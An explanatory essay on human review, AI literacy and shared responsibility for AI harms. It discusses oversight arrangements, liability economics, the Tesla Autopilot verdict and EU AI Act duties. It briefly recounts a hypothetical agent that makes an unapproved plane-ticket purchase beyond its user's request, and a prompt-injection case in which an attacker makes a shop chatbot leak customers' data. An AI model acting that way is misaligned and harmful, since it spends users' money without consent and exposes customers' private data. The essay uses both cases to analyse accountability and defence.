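# Human review and user education in responsible AI

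## What human review and user education add to technical safeguards

Responsible AI means building and using artificial intelligence in ways that prevent harm, keep someone answerable for the harm that still happens, and treat the people it affects fairly. Much of this work is technical, meaning that the safeguards are built into the system itself. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, filter input and output text, and monitor their systems after release, as Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* describes. They use several safeguards together because any one may fail. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) covers this strategy, which is usually called defence-in-depth.

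Human review and user education supplement technical safeguards by relying on people. In human review, a person checks, approves or overrides a system's output. User education teaches AI literacy, the knowledge and skills people need to use AI, or deal with its effects, in an informed way.

### The clinic

Suppose a clinic's doctors consult a language model about their patients. The model is a program that answers written questions with written text, and the company that built it is the developer (EU law uses the word "provider"). The clinic, which chose the model and put it to use, is the deployer. A doctor who types in a question and acts on the answer is a direct user. A patient who takes the medicine the doctor prescribes, without using the model themselves, is an indirect user.

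The reviewer is whoever checks the model's outputs or approves its actions. Here the doctor is both user and reviewer, which is typical. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that the makers of commercial chatbots tell users to check the answers themselves, which makes every user an overseer. But different people can hold the two roles. Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Human Oversight of AI*, describe a mental-health chatbot whose direct user is a patient, while staff act as reviewers by following the conversation and watching for signs of suicidal behaviour.

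### Five points where harm can be stopped

Suppose a doctor asks the model what dose of an antibiotic to give an elderly patient, and the model gives the ordinary adult dose. That dose is too high because the drug leaves the body through the kidneys, and this patient's kidneys are weak.

The earliest chance to prevent this error is during the model's training. The developer can train the model on better medical text, or reward it for asking about kidney function before it names a dose. These purely technical measures help every clinic that uses the model, but they only make the error rarer.

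The filter, a separate program that inspects what enters and leaves the model, is also a technical safeguard. *FUTURE-AI* (Lekadir, Feragen and colleagues, 2023), a guideline for medical AI that 117 experts from 50 countries agreed on, recommends automatic checks for missing or out-of-range inputs and implausible outputs. Such a check would stop a dose ten times too high, but it would miss an ordinary adult dose that is wrong for the patient unless someone had connected the filter to the patient's record and written a rule for that drug.

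When the answer reaches the doctor, the screen can show a warning, a source, or an estimate of how certain the answer is. Lekadir and colleagues want such estimates to be calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the answers marked 80% certain turn out right. The display can't stop an error by itself. It helps only if the doctor has learned what the number means and what to do when it is low, so this step depends on both software and education.

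The doctor's own check is human review in the strict sense, and it depends on two kinds of education. The doctor needs the medical training to know that this drug can harm weak kidneys, and some knowledge of how language models fail, especially that a wrong answer reads as smoothly as a right one. The doctor also needs the authority to overrule the model. *FUTURE-AI* recommends giving clinicians a way to do this, and providing training materials for everyone who uses the model, including technicians and administrators.

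Finally, the patient may raise a concern. A question such as "The hospital told me my kidneys are bad, is this all right?" is a safeguard, and so is a complaint a week later, though by then it mostly protects the next patient. Neither is a technical safeguard or a review that someone was assigned to do. Both depend on basic education, because patients can hardly question the model's part in a prescription if they do not know it had one. Lekadir and colleagues propose an information leaflet for citizens and list complaints among the channels through which developers and clinics should learn of problems. In the oversight systems that Ditz and colleagues model, users' reports go directly to the people responsible for oversight.

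From model training to the individual user, each safeguard covers fewer conversations but draws on more information about the case. Training affects millions of conversations but includes nothing about a particular patient. That patient can check only their own conversation, but may be the only person present who remembers what the hospital said.

### What technical measures leave over

The wrong dose got past the training and the filter because it looked like a correct one. Better engineering would catch this error, and much medical software already does. The case for human review and user education rests on errors that engineering cannot fully eliminate, and it has three parts.

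One difficulty in testing language models is that their outputs are open-ended. Older systems gave a single prediction or risk score, which a tester could compare with what happened. A language model writes paragraphs or code, which, as Mitchell and colleagues note, often have no single correct answer to check against. A developer can test a model on a thousand dosing questions from a textbook, but there is no answer key for a paragraph on which of a patient's three illnesses to treat first.

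People also put AI systems to uses nobody foresaw. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, discusses this problem. Every design assumes certain conditions, such as legible road markings for a self-driving car, and those conditions do not always hold. A clinic might buy a model to answer questions about drugs and find within a month that doctors are also using it to draft letters to frightened parents, some in languages the developer never tested. The clinic cannot count on the system to stop and refer these cases to a person. The EDPS warns that a system may register high uncertainty and continue anyway if nobody has built in a way to hand the case over.

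Finally, nobody can list every possible error before release. Mitchell and colleagues make this argument about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps with little instruction. Agents are designed to be flexible, so their possible sequences of actions, and therefore their possible failures, cannot be fully listed. Most deployers also cannot afford to test multi-step behaviour thoroughly. The argument is weaker for a model that only answers questions. People can still ask it an unlimited number of questions, but its answers have no effect until somebody acts on them.

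All this shows that some errors will get past technical safeguards, but not that a person will catch them. The open-endedness that makes errors hard to filter also makes them hard for a reader to spot. The EDPS says that just including a human is unlikely to prevent wrongful or harmful outcomes, and blames poor implementation and reviewers' lack of control over the system.

Defence-in-depth gives less protection when the layers tend to miss the same errors. Suppose a filter misses one wrong answer in ten, and a doctor reading a random batch of wrong answers would also miss one in ten. If the two sets of misses were independent, one wrong answer in a hundred would get past both. But the filter removes the absurd answers and leaves the plausible ones, which a doctor finds hardest to spot, and a doctor who knows about the filter may read less carefully. The true figure would then lie somewhere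 between one in a hundred and one in ten, depending on how the clinic arranges the work. This is presumably why the EDPS (2026), in a later checklist, calls for organisational practices, training and technical safeguards to support human oversight together, with stricter arrangements where the risk is higher.

### In the loop and on the loop

Human review comes in two basic arrangements. With a human in the loop, a person must review or approve an output or action before it takes effect, as when a clinic's model drafts replies to patients' messages and a doctor has to press "send". With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in, as when the model sends the replies itself and a nurse follows them on a monitor.

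Approval and supervision differ in practice when the person stops paying attention. If the doctor in the loop goes to lunch, messages pile up and patients wait, whereas the model keeps answering if the nurse on the loop is away. Inattention to an approval step therefore causes delay, at least as long as the person really reads before approving, while inattention during supervision lets the model act unchecked. But approval takes a person's time for every item, which is why organisations are tempted to give it up as volumes grow.

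Some of the vocabulary of human review is military. *Losing Humanity* (2012), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, sorted robotic weapons into three groups: those that fire only on a human command (in the loop), those that fire on their own but can be overridden by an operator (on the loop), and those that fire without human involvement (out of the loop). The report quotes a US Air Force passage that already expected people to move from in the loop to on the loop. Human Rights Watch did not assume that being on the loop gave an operator real control. It cited the military analyst Peter W. Singer on the C-RAM, a gun that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells, whose operator has about half a second to veto the machine. The organisation classed the C-RAM as automatic, a step short of autonomous, but it counted a weapon as fully autonomous if supervision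 was so limited that the person was effectively out of the loop. Human Rights Watch (2013) noted that a US government directive similarly includes human-supervised weapons in its term "autonomous weapon system".

The same doubt applies to approval in an office. The EDPS reasons that if an operator accepts a system's output mainly because a system produced it, the decision is in effect automated, even if a person signed it.

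### Three origins of the human in the loop

Mitchell and colleagues use "human in the loop" more broadly, to mean any arrangement in which people take part in a system's operation, even if they only label data. They trace the idea to three fields, each of which gave people a different role.

In aviation, the pilot is there to prevent unintended harm by taking over when the autopilot fails. The founding text cited in this field is Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" (1983), which is mostly about industrial plants but applies just as well to cockpits. Bainbridge saw that the more the automation does, the less practice the operator gets for taking over when it stops. In the debate over autonomous weapons, the person's job is to authorise the use of force and answer for it, even if the machine's aim is better. In machine learning, people have the humbler role of supplying labels and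 corrections for the program to learn from. In one branch of that work, active learning, the program selects which examples a person should label.

The clinic's doctor is supposed to catch the wrong dose, take responsibility for the prescription and, if the developer collects users' corrections, help train the next version of the model. These three jobs make different demands. To protect this patient, the doctor has to catch the error before the first pill, whereas a correction is still useful to the developer a week later. Signing the prescription makes the doctor responsible for it, even if nobody has read it. When a vendor or regulator promises a human in the loop, it helps to ask which of these jobs they mean.

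### Direct and indirect users

The distinction between people who use a system and people who live with its results comes from value sensitive design, a method for bringing ethical considerations into the design of technology from the start. *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, by Friedman, Kahn and Borning, divides the people and organisations with a stake in a system into direct stakeholders, who interact with the system or its output, and indirect stakeholders, who are all the others affected by its use. In the paper's example, designers of computerised patient records had often considered hospitals, insurers, doctors and nurses, but had given too little thought to patients' privacy.

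The terms "direct user" and "indirect user" divide people slightly differently from "direct stakeholder" and "indirect stakeholder". A patient who reads a letter drafted by the model might count as a direct stakeholder, but is still an indirect user, because the doctor runs the model and decides what to do with its text. Someone who consults a chatbot at home about the same illness becomes a direct user. Friedman and colleagues allowed for such overlaps. For example, a city planner who works with a traffic simulation and lives in the city it simulates belongs to both classes.

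The category's weakness is its size, since almost anyone could claim to be indirectly affected by a widely used system. Friedman and colleagues conceded this, and their rule of thumb was to prioritize people who are strongly affected and large groups who are somewhat affected. *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work* (2026) reports that researchers have since narrowed the definition to people whom the technology "significantly" implicates. The designer must still judge what is significant, and the paper warns that unexamined intuitions about whom to include have already done severe harm, often to marginalized people.

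### Relying on AI too much and too little

Appropriate reliance on a model means accepting its answers when they are right and rejecting them when they are wrong. Overreliance is when a doctor accepts a wrong answer, and underreliance is when the doctor rejects a right one. Underreliance can hurt a patient just as badly if the model has detected something the doctor missed.

To review a model's answers well, a person must be able to tell the right ones from the wrong ones, which takes more than an appropriate overall level of trust. Suppose a model is right 90 times in 100, and a doctor who knows this accepts 90 answers and rejects 10 chosen at random. The doctor's level of trust matches the model's accuracy, but on average the review will catch only one of the 10 errors and reject 9 correct answers. To do better, the doctor needs some information or skill relevant to the particular answer.

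Automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence or one's own judgment, is one of several causes of overreliance. A doctor who follows a model's recommended dose despite having kidney results that contradict it shows automation bias. If the doctor never had the results, or had no time to look at them, the reliance has a different cause and needs a different remedy. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* summarises 2024 guidance from the World Health Organization, which warns that large AI models that handle both text and images can encourage automation bias among health professionals.

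## Why responsibility is shared among developers, deployers and users

Several people could have stopped the wrong antibiotic dose in the clinic: the engineers who trained the model, the manager who bought it without connecting it to patients' records, and the doctor who read the answer. If the drug damages the patient's kidneys, each can blame the others. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 white paper for OpenAI by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, describes this difficulty for AI agents. In its example, a user asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and the agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, which the user notices too late for a refund. The developer could have made the model better at following users' wishes. The deployer could have blocked purchases that nobody had approved, and the user could have refused to let a system widely known to be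 unreliable make purchases. Even the airline could have asked for a human's consent. Shavit and colleagues worried that every party could blame another, and that the blame could fall on someone who had no reasonable way to prevent the harm.

*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) follows the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart in distinguishing four meanings of "responsibility": causing an event, having a duty that comes with a role, being liable to a legal penalty, and being morally to blame. A doctor who signs for the wrong dose helped cause the error and had a duty to check the dose, but may not deserve blame if the clinic's software hid the patient's kidney results. The case for sharing responsibility is mostly about duties, meaning who should take which precautions before anything goes wrong. Liability also matters because the prospect of a legal penalty gives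 people a reason to do their duty.

### What each party knows and controls

The developer knows how it trained and tested the model, and can change the model's behaviour for everyone at once. The deployer knows the setting. Shavit and colleagues use "deployer" for whoever builds and runs the system around the model, which includes writing the model's standing instructions, connecting it to other software and designing the user interface. They point out that the deployer may know more about the field than the developer or even the user. In the clinic, a software supplier does some of that work, but the clinic itself decides which records the model can read and how many minutes a doctor has for each patient. The user knows the case at hand, and may be the only one watching as the system works on it.

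The right division of responsibility depends on the setting. Shavit and colleagues suggest that a doctor who uses a diagnostic agent in a hospital might carry more of the responsibility, but that when consumers use a diagnostic app, the company behind it might carry more. Unlike most consumers, a doctor can judge a diagnosis.

At a roundtable convened by AI Singapore, a research programme, participants from industry, government and academia discussed who is best placed to manage each risk. Norhashim's *AI Governance Roundtable #1* records that they compared developers to two kinds of supplier. A supplier of raw materials is responsible only for the general soundness of the material, while a maker of components is responsible for much more, because its design choices shape the finished product and only it understands the components' flaws. Publishing a model's inner workings could reduce the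 developer's share of responsibility, since deployers can then look for flaws themselves.

Some participants compared developers to universities, which train graduates but do not answer for what the graduates do. The analogy leaves out that universities are largely excused because graduates can answer for their own conduct. Porter and colleagues take the usual view that an AI system cannot answer for its conduct, because it is not a legal person and does not act voluntarily. When a model does the work, some person or institution must therefore take on the share of responsibility a graduate would have carried.

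### Errors that remain, and someone to answer for them

Someone has to deal with the errors that technical measures miss, and the developer is not present when those errors reach the clinic. This is a good reason to give the doctor that task, provided that the doctor can do it.

Another argument for involving a person is that someone can then be held accountable, even if review makes decisions no more accurate. Suppose a doctor checks a model's prescriptions but does not improve them on average. The patient can still ask the doctor for reasons, and a medical board can question the doctor and, if necessary, revoke the doctor's license. Shavit and colleagues similarly call for at least one "human entity" to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm an agent causes, because nobody has an incentive to prevent the harm unless somebody stands to lose from it.

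But the "human entity" that answers for a model can be a corporation. The need for someone to answer is a reason to name an accountable party, but it does not by itself require a person to check every output. A clinic could answer for its model much as a railway company answers for its signals. A doctor's signature adds accountability when the doctor can explain the decision to the patient and change it, but adds only a name when the doctor can do neither.

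### How industry documents divide the work

Industry groups have borrowed their approach from cloud computing, where the company that runs the servers and the customer who rents them each secure their own part. A 2025 article from ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security managers, compares the model's developer to a car manufacturer, the company that builds a service on the model to a dealership, and the user to a driver. Under this division, the developer makes the product safe and writes the manual. The service company explains the developer's terms in language customers can understand, filters content and keeps logs. The user has to control what goes into the system, check the output for accuracy and take responsibility for it, just as a driver is responsible for speeding or causing an accident.

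The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), gives users much less responsibility. Their three duties are to follow the rules for appropriate use, report anything odd, and limit the data they enter. Most of the document divides work among organisations, on the principle that each component should have exactly one accountable party.

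CoSAI illustrates shared responsibility with prompt injection, an attack in which someone gives a model text containing instructions that override its proper ones. Suppose an attacker uses it to make a shop's chatbot reveal customers' personal data. The model's developer is responsible for how vulnerable the model is to such attacks and for documenting its known weaknesses. The cloud platform is responsible for keeping each customer's systems separate, which limits the damage. The application's builder is responsible for the filters and access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the data, and the shop for deciding what the chatbot could access. CoSAI wants investigators to ask which controls failed and who must fix each one, instead of looking for one culprit.

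Making each party responsible for its own part of the system removes the excuse that each thought another was handling the problem. It works less well for harms that arise from how the parts interact. In a clinic, for example, the filter may have met its specification and the doctor may have done all that a six-minute appointment allowed, yet a patient could still be harmed. Someone has to be responsible for the decision to rely on that combination, and the clinic is the obvious candidate.

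Private agreements can also divide responsibility badly. Norhashim notes that a deployer with few developers to choose from may face take-it-or-leave-it terms, and that ordinary users may not learn from standard terms and conditions who is responsible for what. Laws on unfair contract terms limit how much risk a company can sign away. Banks bargain harder because they are directly liable for failures and bias in their AI systems. Insurance can compensate people for harm, though participants feared that it might also make companies less careful. Participants also said that people who feel remote from the controls tend to trust a system too much and feel less responsible for what it does. A contractual duty to check the system may not make these users more likely to check it.

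### When both sides can take care

Economists have a simple way to ask whether a duty is worth imposing. Brown (1973), in *Toward an Economic Theory of Liability*, modelled accidents in which both the injurer and the victim can take precautions. According to *A Simple Model of Efficient Tort*, this was the first formal economic model of torts, the wrongs for which courts award compensation. Shavell, in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, calls such cases bilateral accidents. If the injurer spends *x* on care, the victim spends *y*, and an accident does harm *h* with probability *p*(*x*, *y*), the best outcome for society is the one that minimises

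*x* + *y* + *p*(*x*, *y*) × *h*.

Suppose a wrong answer does harm worth 1,000. The developer can add a safeguard that costs 20 per case, and the user can do a check that costs 15.

| Who takes care | Cost of care | Chance of harm | Expected harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 10% | 100 | 100 |
| Developer only | 20 | 4% | 40 | 60 |
| User only | 15 | 6% | 60 | 75 |
| Both | 35 | 2% | 20 | 55 |
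| Both, but user checks work badly | 35 | 3.5% | 35 | 70 |

If the check works, both parties should act, because that gives the lowest total, 55. Once the safeguard is in place, the check costs 15 and removes another 20 of expected harm. If users check badly and the two measures together only bring the chance down to 3.5%, the check still costs 15 but removes just 5. The total is then 70, so society would do better to drop the user's duty and rely on the safeguard alone, for a total of 60.

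The result depends on which errors the user catches. On its own, the check removes 40% of the harm. If it also removed 40% of the harm the safeguard let through, the chance of harm would be 2.4% and the total 59, which is barely better than the safeguard alone. The check is clearly worthwhile only if users are especially good at catching what the safeguard misses. A doctor may be, when the error depends on something the patient said. But when the safeguard misses errors because they look plausible, the doctor probably catches fewer than 40% of them, and if the chance of harm is above 2.5%, requiring the check is a waste.

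Who pays for the harm affects who takes care. Suppose the user is the person harmed. If users always bear the whole loss, the developer saves 20 by leaving out the safeguard, and the total is 75. If the developer always compensates them in full, users have no financial reason to check, and the total is 60. Brown found that a negligence rule, under which the developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, can do better. The developer then installs the safeguard because it costs 20, which is less than the harm it would otherwise have to pay for, and users check because they bear any remaining harm.

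Each party's share of a loss has to depend on what that party did, because a fixed split can leave a developer with too little reason to pay for a worthwhile safeguard. If the developer paid a third of every loss however careful it had been, a safeguard that cost 20 and reduced expected harm by 40 would save it only about 13, so it would not pay for the safeguard.

When only one party can bear the cost, the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that it should be the "cheapest cost avoider", an idea from his book *The Cost of Accidents* (1970). In a 1972 article, he and Jon Hirschoff described this as the party best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the comparison. In the invented example, that party is the developer, since 60 is less than 75. Developers also see error rates across many conversations, while a user sees only a few. But the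 cheapest avoider can change from one error to the next. By asking one question, the doctor can find out that this patient's kidneys are weak much more easily than the developer could.

All of this assumes that people know the risks. If users believe that a tool is safer than it is, they will skip a worthwhile check even when they would bear the loss themselves. In that case, the same theory supports making the producer bear more of the loss. Language models seem to be such a case, because their wrong answers read as smoothly as their right ones.

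### The moral crumple zone and other objections

The duty in the table's last row achieves little, yet the person who holds it can still be blamed when the system fails. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies the social effects of automation, named this position after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. She argued that the human operator nearest to a complex automated system can absorb the moral and legal blame and so protect the system, even if the operator had little control over it. Her cases included the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, after which much of the blame fell on operators and pilots who had been struggling with confusing automation.

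The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a column first written for the Financial Times, applies Elish's idea to people who approve AI decisions. If the system produces work faster than they can review it, and encourages them to trust it, blaming them may be unfair and may leave the real fault unfixed. The column mentions reports that Amazon requires senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. This rule could be a safeguard or a crumple zone, depending largely on how much time the senior engineers get to review the changes.

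Defenders of human review can accept all of this and reply that the problem is how responsibility is allocated, not that it is shared. Porter and colleagues propose that an assigned duty should be clear, suit its context, be achievable with the person's abilities and support, and not conflict with the person's other duties. Expecting a driver to take over instantly from a self-driving car is not achievable. Telling a doctor to check every answer carefully and also see ten patients an hour gives them conflicting duties. The column cites aviation as an arrangement that has improved, because pilots learn how the automation can fail and sometimes fly by hand to keep up their skills. Airlines have to pay for that training, though, and a deployer that adopted AI to save staff time may be reluctant to spend that time on training.

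Ben Green raised a broader objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies and argued that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies expect, a claim that depends on evidence about how often reviewers miss errors. If he is right, an oversight rule can make things worse by making a flawed system look acceptable. The agency can then use the system, the vendor can sell it, and both can blame the front-line official when it fails. Green wanted agencies to show in advance that an algorithm suits the decision and that the proposed oversight works, then submit that case to public review.

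Removing the oversight rule would leave the same flawed algorithm running with nobody watching it if the agency was going to buy the system anyway. Green's argument is therefore strongest where the purchase was approved because a human was promised in the loop. He supported his argument with policy texts and earlier experiments, but did not compare agencies that had such a rule with agencies that did not. His proposal is easier to accept than his account of the problem, because even someone who thinks most reviewers catch errors can reasonably ask for proof before relying on them.

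Elish feared that the user would get too much of the blame. The legal scholar Andrew Selbst saw the opposite danger, that nobody may be legally at fault. Negligence depends on whether a person took reasonable care against foreseeable harms. In *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (2020), Selbst argued that AI tools make this test hard to apply to the people who use them. Users often cannot predict a tool's particular errors, and human attention and understanding limit how well they can supervise it. The tools also bring security weaknesses into decisions that previously involved no software, and their errors may fall more heavily on some groups than on others. A court might reasonably find that a doctor who used such a tool was not careless, which is fair to the doctor but leaves the patient without compensation.

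One answer to Selbst is that, although the doctor could not foresee this error, the clinic and the developer could foresee that a certain share of answers would be wrong and could have planned for it. Legislatures have begun to require such planning by law. Without these laws, an injured patient has to work out which company's precautions fell short, often with no access to its records.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that oversight should be a joint effort, but that responsibility for it is only nominally shared and now falls "almost entirely on users". They describe the means users would need to check a system effectively as "virtually absent". This claim concerns oversight during use. Developers still do nearly all of the training and filtering, so users do not necessarily carry most of the burden of safety as a whole. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to build software that helps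 people stay alert and understand what an agent is doing, and deployers to provide training, breaks and working conditions that keep reviewers capable.

Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt, just as they learned how far to trust search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas the user of an agent is expected to authorise its actions, often partway through a long plan. That seems right for agents, and it can be checked against records of how people approve coding agents' actions. The comparison with search engines is stronger for a chatbot that only answers questions.

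### Benavides v. Tesla

In ISACA's example, a careless driver is solely responsible for an accident. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami did not hold the driver solely responsible for a real accident involving Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. Autopilot could steer and slow the car while the driver was supposed to watch the road and be ready to step in, which is a human-on-the-loop arrangement.

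In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV (Insurance Journal, 2026). The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee testified that he had "trusted the technology too much" and had believed that the car would warn him and brake if there was something ahead (Michigan Public, *A jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*, 2025).

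The jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It valued the victims' losses at about $129 million, and Tesla's share was $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. McGee was not a defendant because he had already settled with the victims.

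The plaintiffs accepted that McGee had been negligent. According to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025), they argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, had done too little to make sure they paid attention, and had chosen a name that exaggerated what the system could do. Insurance Journal's *Tesla Failed to Stop Autopilot Misuse, Safety Expert Testifies* (2025) reports that Missy Cummings, an engineering professor who testified for the plaintiffs, said drivers had trouble getting at the owner's manual, which held critical warnings, and that Tesla was having problems with drivers ignoring the car's alerts even before the crash. In the economists' terms, Tesla was relying on users' care after it had evidence that this care was failing.

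Tesla blamed McGee alone. Its lawyer told the jury that the company warned drivers to keep their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and that McGee had driven through the same intersection 30 or 40 times without crashing. Business groups supported Tesla's appeal in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). They argued that McGee had overridden the car's safety features by pressing the accelerator, and that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash. The missing features could also cause crashes, since a car that brakes for hazards outside its lane may brake for hazards that do not exist and be hit from behind. The groups warned that manufacturers will stop adding safety technologies if adding one exposes them to huge damages for leaving out others.

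They also said that the features were not customary in 2019, though Cummings had testified that other carmakers were already blocking driver assistance on unsuitable roads. Both statements can be true if a few manufacturers did so and most did not. *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation* (Curley, 2026) reports the opposite view of incentives from an association of plaintiffs' lawyers, which said that liability encourages companies to make better and safer products. The two-sided model allows for both effects, because damages encourage precautions when they match the harm a company could cheaply have prevented, but can discourage useful products when they far exceed it.

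Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages. The appeal was still open on 9 November 2026, when *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reported that Tesla was again urging the judges to set the verdict aside because of McGee's recklessness. The plaintiffs dispute Tesla's claim that a pretrial agreement limits the total to $172 million even if the verdict survives.

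The verdict helps bystanders more than it helps users. Most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver, according to Marquette Law School's commentary, and in most American states a driver who was 67% at fault would have collected nothing. Marquette's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* reports that in the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, the driver had been drinking and the jury put no blame on Tesla. The same flaw can therefore cost a manufacturer hundreds of millions of dollars or nothing, depending on whether it hurts a bystander or the driver.

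### How people divide the blame

Experiments suggest that the Miami jury's split was not unusual. In *Drivers Are Blamed More than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad, Sydney Levine and colleagues asked people to judge imaginary crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who could override the first, and either could be a human or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, participants put more blame on that driver, whether human or machine. When both made mistakes, as when the car steered towards the pedestrian and the human failed to step in, participants blamed the machine less. The researchers feared that juries would therefore be too lenient with faulty automation, and suggested that safety standards for such cars might have to come from legislation.

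McGee's 67% share fits this pattern, though a jury that disliked his conduct for ordinary reasons could have reached the same figure. The punitive damages do not fit it well. Participants in the experiment read short descriptions, whereas the jurors heard weeks of evidence about what Tesla knew.

The prospect of blame can affect how doctors treat an AI system's advice. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer gave 2,000 American adults a story in which a patient came to harm after a doctor had accepted or rejected an AI system's recommendation. If the system had recommended standard care, participants judged doctors who followed the advice more favourably than doctors who did not. If it had recommended something unusual, participants did not similarly favour doctors who rejected the advice and gave standard care. In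 a 2025 study by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, mock jurors were more likely to hold a radiologist liable for missing an abnormality if an AI system had spotted it.

A doctor who may have to justify overruling a model has a reason to agree with it whether or not it is right. If the model recommends the ordinary adult dose of an antibiotic for a patient with weak kidneys, following it looks like standard care. Lowering the dose is the better decision, but if the infection then spreads, the doctor will have to explain why they overruled the model.

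## What laws and standards require of each party

Courts usually decide who was careless after someone is harmed. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, gives developers and deployers separate duties in advance. Most of these duties concern "high-risk" systems. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) reports that the European Commission expected such systems to make up 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or is used in a sensitive field such as hiring, education or credit scoring. The clinic's dosing model would be high-risk if EU law treats it as a medical device that an outside body must assess.

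A company cannot avoid these duties by putting a human in the loop. According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines* (2026) on classification, quoted in Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), human involvement "has no effect" on whether a system is high-risk. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

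### The developer's duties

Article 9 of the AI Act sets an order for the developer's safety measures. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, has the current text. The developer must first design risks out as far as is technically feasible, then add controls for those it cannot eliminate. It must also give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. A developer that could easily make its model check kidney results would therefore struggle to justify telling doctors in the manual to check them instead.

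Article 13 covers that manual, which the Act calls the instructions for use. The developer must state how accurate the system was in testing and which known circumstances could make it less accurate. Where appropriate, the developer must also report how well the system works for particular groups, which for the clinic could mean patients with weak kidneys. The instructions must also describe the human oversight measures.

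Article 14 requires the developer to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The developer can build oversight measures into the product, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
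- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each output, so a human-on-the-loop arrangement can satisfy it. But when a system identifies people from their faces or other biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

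### The deployer's duties

Under Article 26, the deployer must follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system poses a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the developer and the authorities.

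The requirement for "authority" over the output rules out some arrangements, such as one in which a nurse who spots a wrong dose needs a manager's permission to change it. "Support" is vaguer. The Act sets no maximum caseload or minimum time per case, and Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own staff. A clinic could argue that six minutes per patient is enough, and an inspector could not cite a specific limit in the Act to dispute this.

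Under Article 25, a deployer can also legally become a developer if it changes a system's purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. An employer that sets up a general chatbot to sift job applications could take on the developer's duties, including designing the system for oversight, even though it knows little about how the underlying model works.

### AI literacy before and after July 2026

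Article 4 covers AI literacy and applies to nearly all professional use of AI, whether high-risk or not. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced the article's text, effective 27 July 2026.

| | Old Article 4 (from 2 February 2025) | New Article 4 (from 27 July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | Developers and deployers | Developers and deployers |
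| Whose literacy counts | Staff and others who operate AI on the organisation's behalf | The same people |
| What the organisation must do | Take measures to ensure, to its "best extent", a sufficient level of literacy | Take measures to support the development of literacy |
| Level required | "Sufficient", given people's backgrounds and the context of use | No duty to guarantee a specific level for any individual |
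| Public help | None specified | The Commission and member states must support organisations, and the Commission must publish practical examples |

Recital 8 gives the reasons for the change. Stakeholders had reported that a strict duty did not suit every kind of organisation, and data indicated that it added to the compliance burden, particularly for smaller companies. The European Parliament and Council also called literacy a strategic priority regardless of legal obligations and sanctions. The recital still describes literacy as crucial.

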